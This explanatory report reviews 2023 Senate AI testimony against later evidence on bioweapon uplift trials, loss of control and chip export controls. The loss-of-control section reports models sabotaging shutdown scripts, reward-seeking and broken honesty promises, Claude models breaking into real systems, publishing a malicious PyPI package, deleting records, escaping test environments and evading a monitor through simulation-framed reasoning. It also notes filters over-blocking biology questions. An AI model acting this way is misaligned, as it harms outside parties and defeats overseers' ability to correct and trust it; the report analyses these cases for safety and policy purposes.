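The two trials used models of about the same age but got very different results, probably because they measured different things. By mid-2025 a novice with AI could answer questions that had previously required a specialist, but still had to handle cells without contaminating them, notice when something had gone wrong, and recognise bad advice.

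### Trials with experts

People who already have laboratory skills may gain more, because they can spot a model's mistakes and carry out its good suggestions. In 2025 Anthropic found that biologists with doctorates did 1.97 times as well on a virus-reconstruction exercise with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. It ran further trials for Claude Mythos Preview and described them in its *System Card* (2026) of 7 April, the report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a new model. Biologists with the model earned an average of 64% of the available marks, against 37% for those with only the internet.

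Even so, none of the biologists produced a plan that graders considered both greatly improved by the model and credible in practice, according to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's assessments. The model tended to favor complicated approaches over practical ones and was poor at judging which plans were feasible. These trials tested planning. No laboratory trial of how much AI helps trained biologists seems to be public, which leaves an obvious gap in the evidence.

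| Trial | Participants | Task | Result with AI, compared with internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 36 people in teams | Plan a fictional attack | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists, 50 students | Answer questions about creating a threat | Accuracy up 0.88 and 0.25 points out of ten; not significant |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Produce a harmless virus in a laboratory | 5.2% finished, against 6.6%; not significant |
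| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Solve biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Biologists with doctorates | Plan work on written scenarios | 64% of marks, against 37% |

### Stronger safeguards from 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with the stronger protections of its AI Safety Level 3 standards, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs. The standards cover both the use of the model and the security of its weights. Anthropic activated them partly because, in a trial, the model gave novices notable help with a written exercise on acquiring biological weapons.

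OpenAI followed that summer by classifying ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks online, as "High" in biological and chemical capability. It then gave GPT-5 the same classification. OpenAI defined "High" as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could do this, but applied the safeguards as a precaution.

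By 2026 the companies were using firmer language. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Amodei's 2023 warning was mainly about the first danger, that more people could do what a few specialists already could.

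In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as a CB-1 model. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Unlike the amateurs who worried the MIT instructors, such people would already have money, staff and equipment. In July Anthropic put Claude Opus 5 in the CB-1 category as well. It left out the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 because it judged that the model would give only limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, though it was uncertain about this.

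OpenAI's July *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts all three GPT-5.6 models, including the cheapest, in the "High" category. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 repeats the CB-1 judgment and again places the model below CB-2 "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed this decision, wanted larger trials with people and independent risk assessments.

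Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different protections. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but filters can block a question about biology and pass it to a less capable model. Mythos 5.1 has looser limits, and Anthropic gives direct access to it only to people and organisations it has vetted. The filters also inconvenience legitimate users. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz complained that a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biological questions triggered the switch to the weaker model in the June version.

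OpenAI's protections seem to have been too loose in at least one test. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation whose staff also worked on the MIT paper and the computer-based trial, tested Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that Sol answered 99% of harmless questions but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, while the best systems refused more than 90%. Even a good filter works only while the developer controls the model, so it can't protect an open-weight model that someone has downloaded and altered.

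### How far the forecast came true

Amodei was largely right about the knowledge AI could provide. In mid-2025 novices with AI far outperformed novices without it on specialist questions, and within the three years he had forecast, his own company was treating its models as able to help people with basic training make known weapons. The models now in use do more than repeat what a search engine could find, though sceptics who said in 2023 that chatbots did only that had a fair point about the public evidence at the time.

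His stronger claim, that AI might supply "all the missing pieces", remains unproven. The best laboratory evidence comes from the beginning of his forecast period, when AI did not measurably increase the number of novices who could finish the work. Models have improved a great deal since, so the result may already be out of date, but no laboratory trial of similar size with 2026 models seems to be public. Anthropic is also the main source of evidence for its own chief executive's prediction. OpenAI separately reached a similar classification, which lends the prediction some support, but it classified GPT-5 this way as a precaution and had not demonstrated the danger.

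The number of attacks would be a poor test of the forecast, because Amodei predicted what AI would be able to do if developers added no safeguards, and they did add them. The trials also covered only some of the steps an attack would require. Hong and colleagues' participants worked in a laboratory that someone else had built and stocked, and producing a harmless virus there does not show that a person could obtain a dangerous one or use it to kill large numbers of people.

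Some of the remaining barriers have nothing to do with AI models. Tom Inglesby, a public health researcher, told another Senate subcommittee in November 2023 that the government should require buyers of synthetic DNA to use suppliers that check orders and customers. Unlike filters on chatbots, this rule would work whether an attacker learned biology from Claude, from an open-weight model or at university.

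Amodei wanted restraints in place by 2025 or 2026, and at least Anthropic and OpenAI have introduced them for biology. Each company followed its own policy and its own definition of a dangerous model, and SecureBio's results suggest that some of the restraints worked better than others.

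## The argument that people could lose control of AI

The filters that companies built against biological weapons are meant to stop dangerous users. Bengio and Russell also warned of harm that no user intends.

In his prepared statement, Bengio described three ways AI could cause major harm. The first is deliberate misuse. The second is an accident with a tool, such as when a program that judges loan applications learns from biased records to turn down people of colour, or when officers in a nuclear crisis trust a computer's faulty advice. The third is loss of control, in which an AI system works against the people trying to stop it because being stopped would keep it from its goal. Bengio and Amodei both acknowledged that this might sound like science fiction, but Bengio called it "sound and real computer science".

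### The argument in four steps

Neither professor set the argument out formally, but their prepared statements contain four claims that together make it up:

1. AI systems pursue objectives.
2. People cannot specify those objectives completely.
3. A system is more likely to achieve almost any objective if it stays switched on.
4. A sufficiently capable system could stop people from correcting it or switching it off.

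If all four hold, people could lose control of a system that nobody designed to be hostile. Blumenthal blurred this point in his opening remarks by describing a device "in effect, programmed to resist any turning off", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record. In Bengio's version, the resistance follows from the goal, so nobody has to program it. The system doesn't have to be conscious either. Russell compared this to a chess player losing to a program that is better at chess.

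The claim that AI systems pursue objectives comes from how researchers define intelligence. Russell wrote that researchers decided early in the field's history that a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. People supply those objectives, as when programmers define checkmate for a chess program or a driver gives a navigation app a destination.

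Russell called the difficulty of specifying objectives the King Midas problem, after the Greek myth in which Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, gets exactly what he asked for, and finds that he can't eat. His modern example was social media, where companies set their algorithms to maximise clicks. He told the senators that the algorithms learned to do so by manipulating users and polarising societies. In his written statement, he was more careful. He attributed the finding to theoretical analysis and simulations, and complained that the companies' secrecy prevented anyone from testing it on a large scale. The example illustrates the problem well, but it had not been established as a real case of it.

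Bengio compared the objective given to an AI system to a contract. A company that hires another can't list every circumstance in the contract, so the contractor can keep to the letter of the agreement and exploit the gaps. Economists have studied this problem for decades, and the 2016 Nobel Prize in economics was awarded for work on it. In Bengio's terms, competence and goals are separate, and improving one does not improve the other. A contractor may understand what the client wanted and still exploit a loophole, and an AI system may likewise understand what its makers meant and still not do it.

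With a contract, though, a court can fill the gaps afterwards and make the contractor pay. Bengio worried that with a powerful AI system it might be too late to fix mistakes afterwards. People tend to close a loophole only after someone has exploited it, and he thought they might have only a few chances to get the goals of a superhuman system right.

### Why a machine might resist the off switch

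Bengio supported the claim about staying switched on by citing *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), a paper Russell co-wrote. It describes a robot that can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it may be uncertain what that is.

For example, suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 points on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10), and switching itself off is worth nothing. If the person knows whether the plan is good and will stop a bad one, waiting is worth 6 points on average (0.6 × 10), so the robot does best by leaving the switch alone.

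Now suppose the robot is certain that the plan is worth 10 points. It has nothing to learn from the person, who may also press the switch by mistake. If that happens 5% of the time, waiting is worth 9.5 points and disabling the switch is worth 10. The robot's certainty about the objective therefore gives it a reason to disable the switch, even though it doesn't fear death or want to harm anyone.

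This is why Russell objected specifically to fixed objectives. A possible remedy is to build machines that remain uncertain about what people want and learn it from them. Russell recommended research on this approach but told the senators in writing that it was far too undeveloped for the law to require.

The result depends on the person being a good judge and on the robot representing its own shutdown as a possible outcome. A chess program has an objective but never resists being unplugged, because its calculations cover only the board. The argument therefore applies only to systems that plan about the real world, which barely existed in July 2023. Amodei told Blumenthal that AutoGPT, a program that used chatbots to take actions on the internet, was not particularly effective yet but might be "a taste of the future".

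### What a superhuman system could do

Bengio asked the senators to imagine a superhuman AI system with an internet connection and a bank account. He wrote that it was hard to guarantee that such a system could not copy itself to other computers so that nobody could shut it down, make money through fraud or trading, or pay people to do what it could not do itself. Russell made a similar point about systems that already existed, which could send email, buy goods and services online, and hire people.

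Bengio's argument answers the claim that a program without a body is harmless. But he uses questions to put the burden of proof on doubters, and his conclusion depends mostly on his premise. A system that is better than people at hacking, persuasion and planning could, almost by definition, outmanoeuvre them. The main uncertainty is whether and when anyone will build such a system.

Advocates of the argument also differ in how much they conclude from it. Bengio said that people *could* lose control and that, given the uncertainty, he leaned towards prudence. Russell quoted Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Bourgon (2023) took a similarly strong position that December in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, arguing to another group of senators that people should expect to lose control to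 very capable AI. The four claims support Bengio's conclusion better than Bourgon's, because they describe how a disaster could happen but don't give the probability that developers will fail to prevent it.

### Goals learned by imitation

Russell thought language models made the problem worse, because with them "we don't even know what their objectives are". Developers don't give a chatbot an objective as clear as checkmate. They first train it to imitate human writing. People usually write for a purpose, such as selling a product, winning an election or persuading someone to marry them. Russell thought it reasonable to expect that a model would learn these purposes too, as separate modes of writing, much as it learns separate languages from mixed text. Something in a conversation could then activate one of them.

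His example was "Sydney", an early version of GPT-4 that Microsoft had built into its Bing search engine. In February 2023 it repeatedly told the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Roose tried to change the subject to garden rakes and programming languages, but the chatbot kept saying it loved him. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five prompts, after which the program cleared the model's memory of the exchange.

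The conversation shows that a chatbot can keep doing something that neither its user nor its maker wanted. It is much weaker evidence that the model had a goal of its own. A system trained on huge amounts of fiction might continue a love story because the conversation had begun to resemble one. Clearing the memory also removed any goal it had, and a goal that lasts for one conversation can't sustain a long effort to avoid being switched off.

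Russell thought some harms could occur without a machine resisting people or anyone choosing the outcome. If hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every day, he wrote, a slight tendency in the answers could gradually make the public more hostile towards China and a nuclear war more likely. He thought it acceptable for a model to pursue goals on people's behalf, but almost any personal goal, such as becoming rich or finding a spouse, would be a problem if a machine pursued it for itself. He saw no obvious solution short of abandoning language models as a route to general-purpose AI, and he did not expect companies to do that while investors were putting in billions of dollars a month.

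### Whether models have stable goals

A sceptic can reply that today's models have no lasting goals and only respond to their current input. Russell's account gives this view some support, since he wrote that the same model might try to convince one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax. *Testing Scheming Drivers on Instrumental Convergence Evals*, a small experiment with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, also supports it. Phrases that encouraged the model to think long-term and act independently had opposite effects on its behaviour depending on the rest of the prompt. A model with a settled aim would probably behave less erratically.

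The best evidence on the other side concerns reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a *grader*, usually an automated process, scores the model's outputs, and the behaviour that scored well is strengthened. Developers want the model to learn the task, but it may instead learn to aim for high scores, which researchers call *reward-seeking*. The two are hard to tell apart because they lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

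*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to distinguish models that seek reward from models that care about what their developers want. The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. The researchers gave both copies the same task. A model that cares about what its developers want should follow the leadership in both cases, while a reward-seeker should follow the grader. They put the information into training because a model might have disbelieved it in a prompt, or recognised it as a test.

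They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor it would be honest but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. An earlier version broke it 40% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finished tasks, and 24% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

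The late version was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents, so they did not make an honest model dishonest. Its behaviour changed only when it learned that honesty would be rewarded. This is still worrying because it suggests that the model's good behaviour depended on its expectation of reward.

Højmark and colleagues also studied versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that were trained to cheat on tests. Learning to cheat made the models much more sensitive to the grader's preferences, and the average shift in their behaviour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

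These experiments strongly support the claim that people cannot fully specify objectives. OpenAI's training rewarded something slightly different from what the company wanted, and the model tended to follow the reward. The experiments also partly answer the sceptic, because this tendency appeared across a range of coding tasks and grew with training, although its strength varied by task. But Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model does in particular settings, and they tested versions that OpenAI had not yet given safety training.

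The study provides no evidence for or against the claim about staying switched on. A model might seek approval as an end in itself, or to keep people from modifying it while it pursues something else. Only the second would be the kind of self-protection Bengio described, and the study's method can't distinguish between them.

### Experiments on shutdown

Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, tested self-protection more directly in 2025. It gave models a series of simple mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down if they asked for another problem. The models could edit the shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told o3 to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs.

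Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the model was confused about whether finishing the problems or accepting the shutdown took priority. When they stated plainly that the shutdown did, the models they tested stopped resisting. Palisade later reported that some other models still interfered with the shutdown in some runs despite explicit instructions.

If DeepMind's explanation is right, o3 was only trying to finish its work and had no attachment to its own survival. That fits Bengio's argument quite well, because he said machines would avoid shutdown as a means to an end, not that they would value survival in itself. The experiments therefore support his claim, at least for models with a task to finish and an easy way to prevent the interruption. They also suggest that this particular problem was easy to fix, since a clearer instruction mostly solved it. They did not test whether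 a model could resist a determined human, because Palisade had left the script where the model could edit it.

### The intrusions of 2026

In 2026, the evidence began to come from outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident and published a long analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

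All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told they had no internet access, but the outside company that built the exercises had left the connection open by mistake. The models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking, as is normal in such tests. Each run lasted 10 to 34 hours.

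In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 decided to plant a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. It needed an email address to register an account and a phone number to get the email address, so it looked for cryptocurrency and tried to use credentials for payment services. When that failed, it found a free disposable email provider that PyPI had not blocked. It published three versions of the package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

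In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic at first accepted this as the explanation for the model's behaviour, then withdrew that account. It reran the model from various points in the record with stronger evidence that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies that saw the same evidence without the preceding context were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned its way towards the answer that let it continue.

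The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company with the same name as the fictional one in the exercise, and assumed that it was allowed to attack. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model concluded that it was inside a copy of the entire internet, but stopped when it realised its mistake. It may have stopped only by luck, because it carried on in most reruns. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

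These cases closely resemble Bengio's incomplete contract. The people who wrote the instructions did not specify which systems the models could attack, because they assumed the models could reach only the intended ones. When someone added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Mythos 5's search for money and accounts also fits Russell's warning that systems would acquire more resources to pursue an objective.

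The incidents support the claims about AI pursuing objectives and people failing to specify them, but they neither strengthen nor weaken the claim about AI overpowering human control. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between copies and no attempt to hide the evidence, so the incidents do not show a machine protecting itself. They also do not show that people had lost the power to intervene, since PyPI removed the package in less than an hour.

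Other companies and testers had similar trouble. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic calls the attack the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet in one of its tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for that test.

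### Testing something nobody can stage

Critics can also object that the central scenario is untestable. Nobody can run an experiment in which a superhuman system takes control, and if people avoid disaster, a believer can always say the system was not yet capable enough. This objection is fair for the argument as a whole, but less so for its parts. Researchers can test whether models exploit gaps in their instructions, interfere with shutdown or acquire resources, and the results so far have varied between models. Only the claim that AI could overpower people cannot be tested on existing systems.

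Even the testable parts of the argument are hard to test well, because a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic urges caution in interpreting how often its staged failures occur, because its researchers deliberately look for situations that produce them.

Both problems affected Anthropic's attempts to recreate the 2026 incidents. In a simulation of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the result doesn't show how they would behave in a real system that looked fake.

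Anthropic also built a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. It gave models a task they could not complete honestly. To get the answer, a model had to take over a package manager, upload a malicious dataset to a simulated Hugging Face, steal an access token and read a private dataset. None of the eight released models carried out the attack. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to cheat for reward did so in 38% of runs.

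This finding connects the intrusions with reward-seeking. Models that learn to cheat on small tasks may become more willing to cross serious boundaries, so a badly designed training exercise could have effects far outside that exercise. The evidence comes from one deliberately altered model in one simulation, so it shows that this can happen, but not that it caused OpenAI's incident.

### Bengio's four conditions

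Bengio thought governments could act before settling the whole argument. He listed four conditions for AI to cause major harm and called them choke points, because weakening any one of them would reduce the danger. *Access* concerns who can use or modify a powerful system, and under what rules. *Misalignment* is the gap between what the system does and what people intend. *Intellectual power* depends on the system's algorithms, compute and data. *Scope of action* is how much the system can affect the world, directly or through people.

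The Mythos 5 intrusion did not cause major harm, but all four conditions are visible in it:

| Condition | In the Mythos 5 intrusion | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | An outside company built the test and ran the model without its hacking safeguards | Stricter requirements for outside testers, which Anthropic has since introduced |
| Misalignment | The model discounted evidence that it was attacking real systems | More training on when to give up |
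| Intellectual power | The model could work for hours, get around obstacles and write working malicious code | A less capable model, though testing that ability was the purpose of the exercise |
| Scope of action | An open internet connection let it reach PyPI and the systems that used it | A properly isolated test computer |

Limiting what the AI could do would have been the simplest fix. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have occurred if the tests had been isolated as intended. This suggests that such limits can prevent some harm even if alignment remains unsolved.

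Bengio told Blumenthal that good regulation might make a rogue AI about 100 times less likely. He did not explain the calculation, but a figure of roughly that size could follow from his four conditions. If harm requires all four, and rules make each one three times less likely, harm becomes 81 times less likely.

That multiplication works only if the conditions are independent, and they are not. A more capable system can widen its own scope of action, as OpenAI's models did when they broke out of their test environment. It may also get around access limits by stealing credentials. Improving abilities are therefore most likely to weaken the protections that look simplest today, such as isolation. Bengio seems to have anticipated some of this, since he also wanted laboratories to develop defences in case regulation failed.

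### Amodei's plan to practise on nearer dangers

Amodei thought the long-term risk was too abstract to address directly through policy, so he wanted Congress to start with nearer risks that would "serve as practice". He differed from the two professors partly in emphasis, since he also wanted release tests to measure whether autonomous systems could escape control. He pointed to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that was trying to develop such tests.

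His plan has two advantages. Legislators can write rules for a danger they can describe, and a company that has built filters, monitors and testing teams for one purpose can use them for another. The intrusions provide some support for the second. Anthropic had built classifiers to stop *people* from using Claude for hacking. When it ran them on the records of its first three incidents, they flagged more than 40% of the models' turns in each incident. In ordinary use a single flag is enough to end a session, so this defence against misuse would have stopped a model that was acting on its own.

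But those classifiers were off during the tests because the testers wanted to measure how well the models could hack. Testing for the nearer danger of hacking had therefore created an opening for the more distant danger of losing control of AI.

Other skills transferred less well. Tests for biological misuse measure what a model can do, but testing for loss of control requires finding out what it will do when it has a reason to break the rules. Anthropic's pre-release checks had never included a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and conflicting evidence about whether it was real, and they gave no warning of behaviour this serious. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as a simulation. When the reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

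Practice also helps only if a company acts on what it learns, even when that is inconvenient. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with early exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. The company chose the other version, partly because employees found it much more usable and partly because it suspected the exercises made the model lazy. Its alignment tests showed only a small decline. Anthropic now considers the decision a mistake, and a version trained with a wider range of such exercises scored much better on a later test for self-serving reasoning.

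Amodei's own forecasts left little time for practice, since he thought truly autonomous systems might follow soon after the biological danger. Anthropic introduced its stronger biological protections in May 2025, and the first of the four intrusions came eight months later, in January 2026. By September 2026, Anthropic was supporting a coordinated and verifiable way to pace frontier development, partly because it could not rely on tests to find every failure. This policy addresses the long-term risk much more directly than the one Amodei had offered the senators.

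In his favour, the intrusions were a form of practice. Anthropic called them "valuable warning shots", and its newer models do better on the tests it has built since. In simulated coding tasks that tempted models to break out of their test environment, Mythos 5 tried to do so in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. But learning from small failures requires people to notice them while they are still small, and Anthropic did not discover the January intrusion until August.

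## Controls on chips, chip-making equipment and stolen models

Filters and release tests restrain only the companies that use them. In his prepared statement, Amodei warned that even if Anthropic and other responsible developers made their models safe, bad actors could build an AI system from scratch, steal one from a company's servers, or adapt a powerful open-weight model. His first recommendation, to secure the AI supply chain, addressed building from scratch and theft.

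### Three points of control

Amodei described a chain that runs from chip-making machines to chips to trained models on company servers. He told Hawley that this chain had substantially more bottlenecks than the software side of AI. Bottlenecks are easier for governments to police because only a few companies operate at each one.

The narrowest bottleneck in the chip supply chain is at the start, in the equipment used to make chips. Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The most advanced chips require machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes them. Japanese and American firms lead in several other kinds of equipment. Export controls require these companies to get a licence before selling a machine to a restricted country, and sometimes before supplying parts or maintenance. The machines are hard to smuggle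 because they are huge and few. But a chipmaker can stockpile equipment before a rule takes effect, or use older machines and expose each wafer several times, which costs more and ruins more chips.

It can also buy from a country with looser rules, so American controls depend on the Dutch and Japanese governments. Japan's restrictions took effect two days before the hearing. The problem persists, and ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) mentions a Senate proposal to force such allies to match American limits.

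Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. An export rule on chips sets a level of performance above which an exporter needs a licence. It is easier to evade than a rule on chip-making equipment because chips are small and have many buyers. A dealer can ship them to a permitted country and then on to China. A designer can legally make a chip that falls just below the limit. A Chinese company can also rent chips outside China over the internet.

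At the third point, the AI company itself holds the model, which can be copied at almost no cost. A model with 175 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 350 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Amodei called theft a form of "export" and wanted the law to require strict cybersecurity from frontier developers. *Frontier Model Security*, which Anthropic published on the day of the hearing, recommended two-party control, meaning that no employee should be able to reach the weights without a colleague's approval. Thieves could still hack in, recruit an employee or attack a supplier.

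Weak protection against model theft undermines controls on chips and chip-making equipment. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so a government that could not buy enough chips to train a frontier model could still use a stolen one. It could also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

### Hawley's questions about Taiwan

Hawley first asked where most of the chips were made. After some hesitation, Amodei named TSMC. Hawley then asked whether Congress should limit or prohibit components made in China. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Amodei said he did not know much about that issue and suggested thinking "a little bit in the other direction", about whether American products end up in the wrong places. He gave the theft of models as an example.

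Hawley worried about American dependence on foreign suppliers, while Amodei worried that foreign buyers would get American technology. A ban on Chinese components would have done little about either problem in AI chips, because the United States depended mainly on Taiwan for them. However, CSET (2023), a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that month that China produced about 60% of the world's germanium and 90% of its gallium, and had just announced export restrictions on both. The danger was that China would refuse to sell these materials, and an American ban on buying them would have guaranteed a shortage.

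Hawley then asked what a successful Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do to AI production. Amodei said a very large fraction of the chips passed through Taiwan, which was certainly a hot spot. Russell said that if China invaded the next day, the United States would be "in a huge amount of trouble". He understood there were plans to sabotage TSMC's plants, so China would not simply take them over. Hawley replied that this was the best case, and called for the United States to decouple from China at every possible point in the supply chain.

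Amodei agreed that chip production needed to move to the United States faster. He expected the most frightening uses of AI in two to three years. He thought new factories would take about five to seven years, but invited correction on that estimate.

The estimate was good for the most important plant, TSMC's first Arizona factory. TSMC announced the factory in May 2020 and, five days before the hearing, postponed production there to 2025 because it lacked skilled workers. Volume production in fact began in late 2024. In October 2025, almost five and a half years after the announcement, Nvidia and TSMC presented the first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips made there. The chips still had to go to Taiwan then for advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory.

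Intel did much worse. It announced two factories in Ohio in January 2022 and planned to open the first in 2025, but has since postponed the opening to 2030 or 2031. Russell had also mentioned Intel's plans for Germany, which the company cancelled in July 2025. The American plants therefore reduced the dependence on Taiwan only slightly during the years Amodei was most worried about.

### Export controls since the hearing

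The United States first restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China in October 2022. The chip limit depended partly on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia sold China versions with slower connections. In October 2023 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes American export rules, closed that loophole. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* describes the new rules as an attempt to restrict both what China could buy and what it could make.

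The controls became tighter until early 2025 and have since moved in both directions.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips and chip-making equipment going to China | Tighter |
| November 2023 | New performance limits; more countries and equipment covered | Tighter |
| December 2024 | More chip-making equipment covered, including some made abroad, and the fast memory that AI chips use | Tighter |
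| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: licences for chips worldwide and for some model weights | Tighter, but never enforced |
| April to July 2025 | Sales to China of Nvidia's H20 chip stopped, then allowed again | Reversed |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of sales to China of the more powerful H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences for renting chips to Chinese companies and for exports to five more countries | Tighter |

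The December 2024 change, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions*, uses a legal device by which the United States claims authority over goods made in other countries with American technology or equipment. This device gives American controls much of their reach.

The most ambitious measure was the AI Diffusion Rule, issued in the last week of the Biden administration. It capped chip exports to roughly 150 countries, according to Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*. Microsoft thought the rule went further than security required. Anthropic wanted stronger controls and suggested agreements between governments for the biggest buyers. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

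In January 2026 the same administration relaxed the rules on sales to China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that applications to sell the H200 would be refused with case-by-case review. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge, said in the bureau's announcement that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". At the same time, the government raised tariffs on chips with the same performance, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

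Amodei had argued for the opposite. In September 2025 he called chips the "single ingredient" in which the United States had the greatest advantage, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic CEO sees 3 areas where policymakers can help with AI* (2025). That month Anthropic stopped serving companies under Chinese majority ownership worldwide, which he said cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. The lost revenue is some evidence that he wanted the controls for more than commercial advantage.

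### Renting chips in other countries

For years, Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad that they could not import. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, put this rented capacity at the equivalent of 1 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026 and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027. American officials also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented computing power to Chinese firms, of diverting physical Nvidia chips to China. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

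A week later the government issued a rule on remote use, which took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The same applies if someone later starts using the chips for this purpose. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

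"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. That is far too few to train a frontier model in a reasonable time, so the rule also covers ordinary commercial customers.

Data centres that work together as one system count as one under the rule. A Chinese company could still try to rent 700 chips from each of many unconnected suppliers. This would be a poor way to train a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it could work well for answering users' questions. Customers could also avoid the requirement by hiding who owns them, since it depends on what the exporter knows.

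The rule adds a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports, as are the recommendation systems of online shops and social media, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions. Commerce also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, something a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan he had never seen before.

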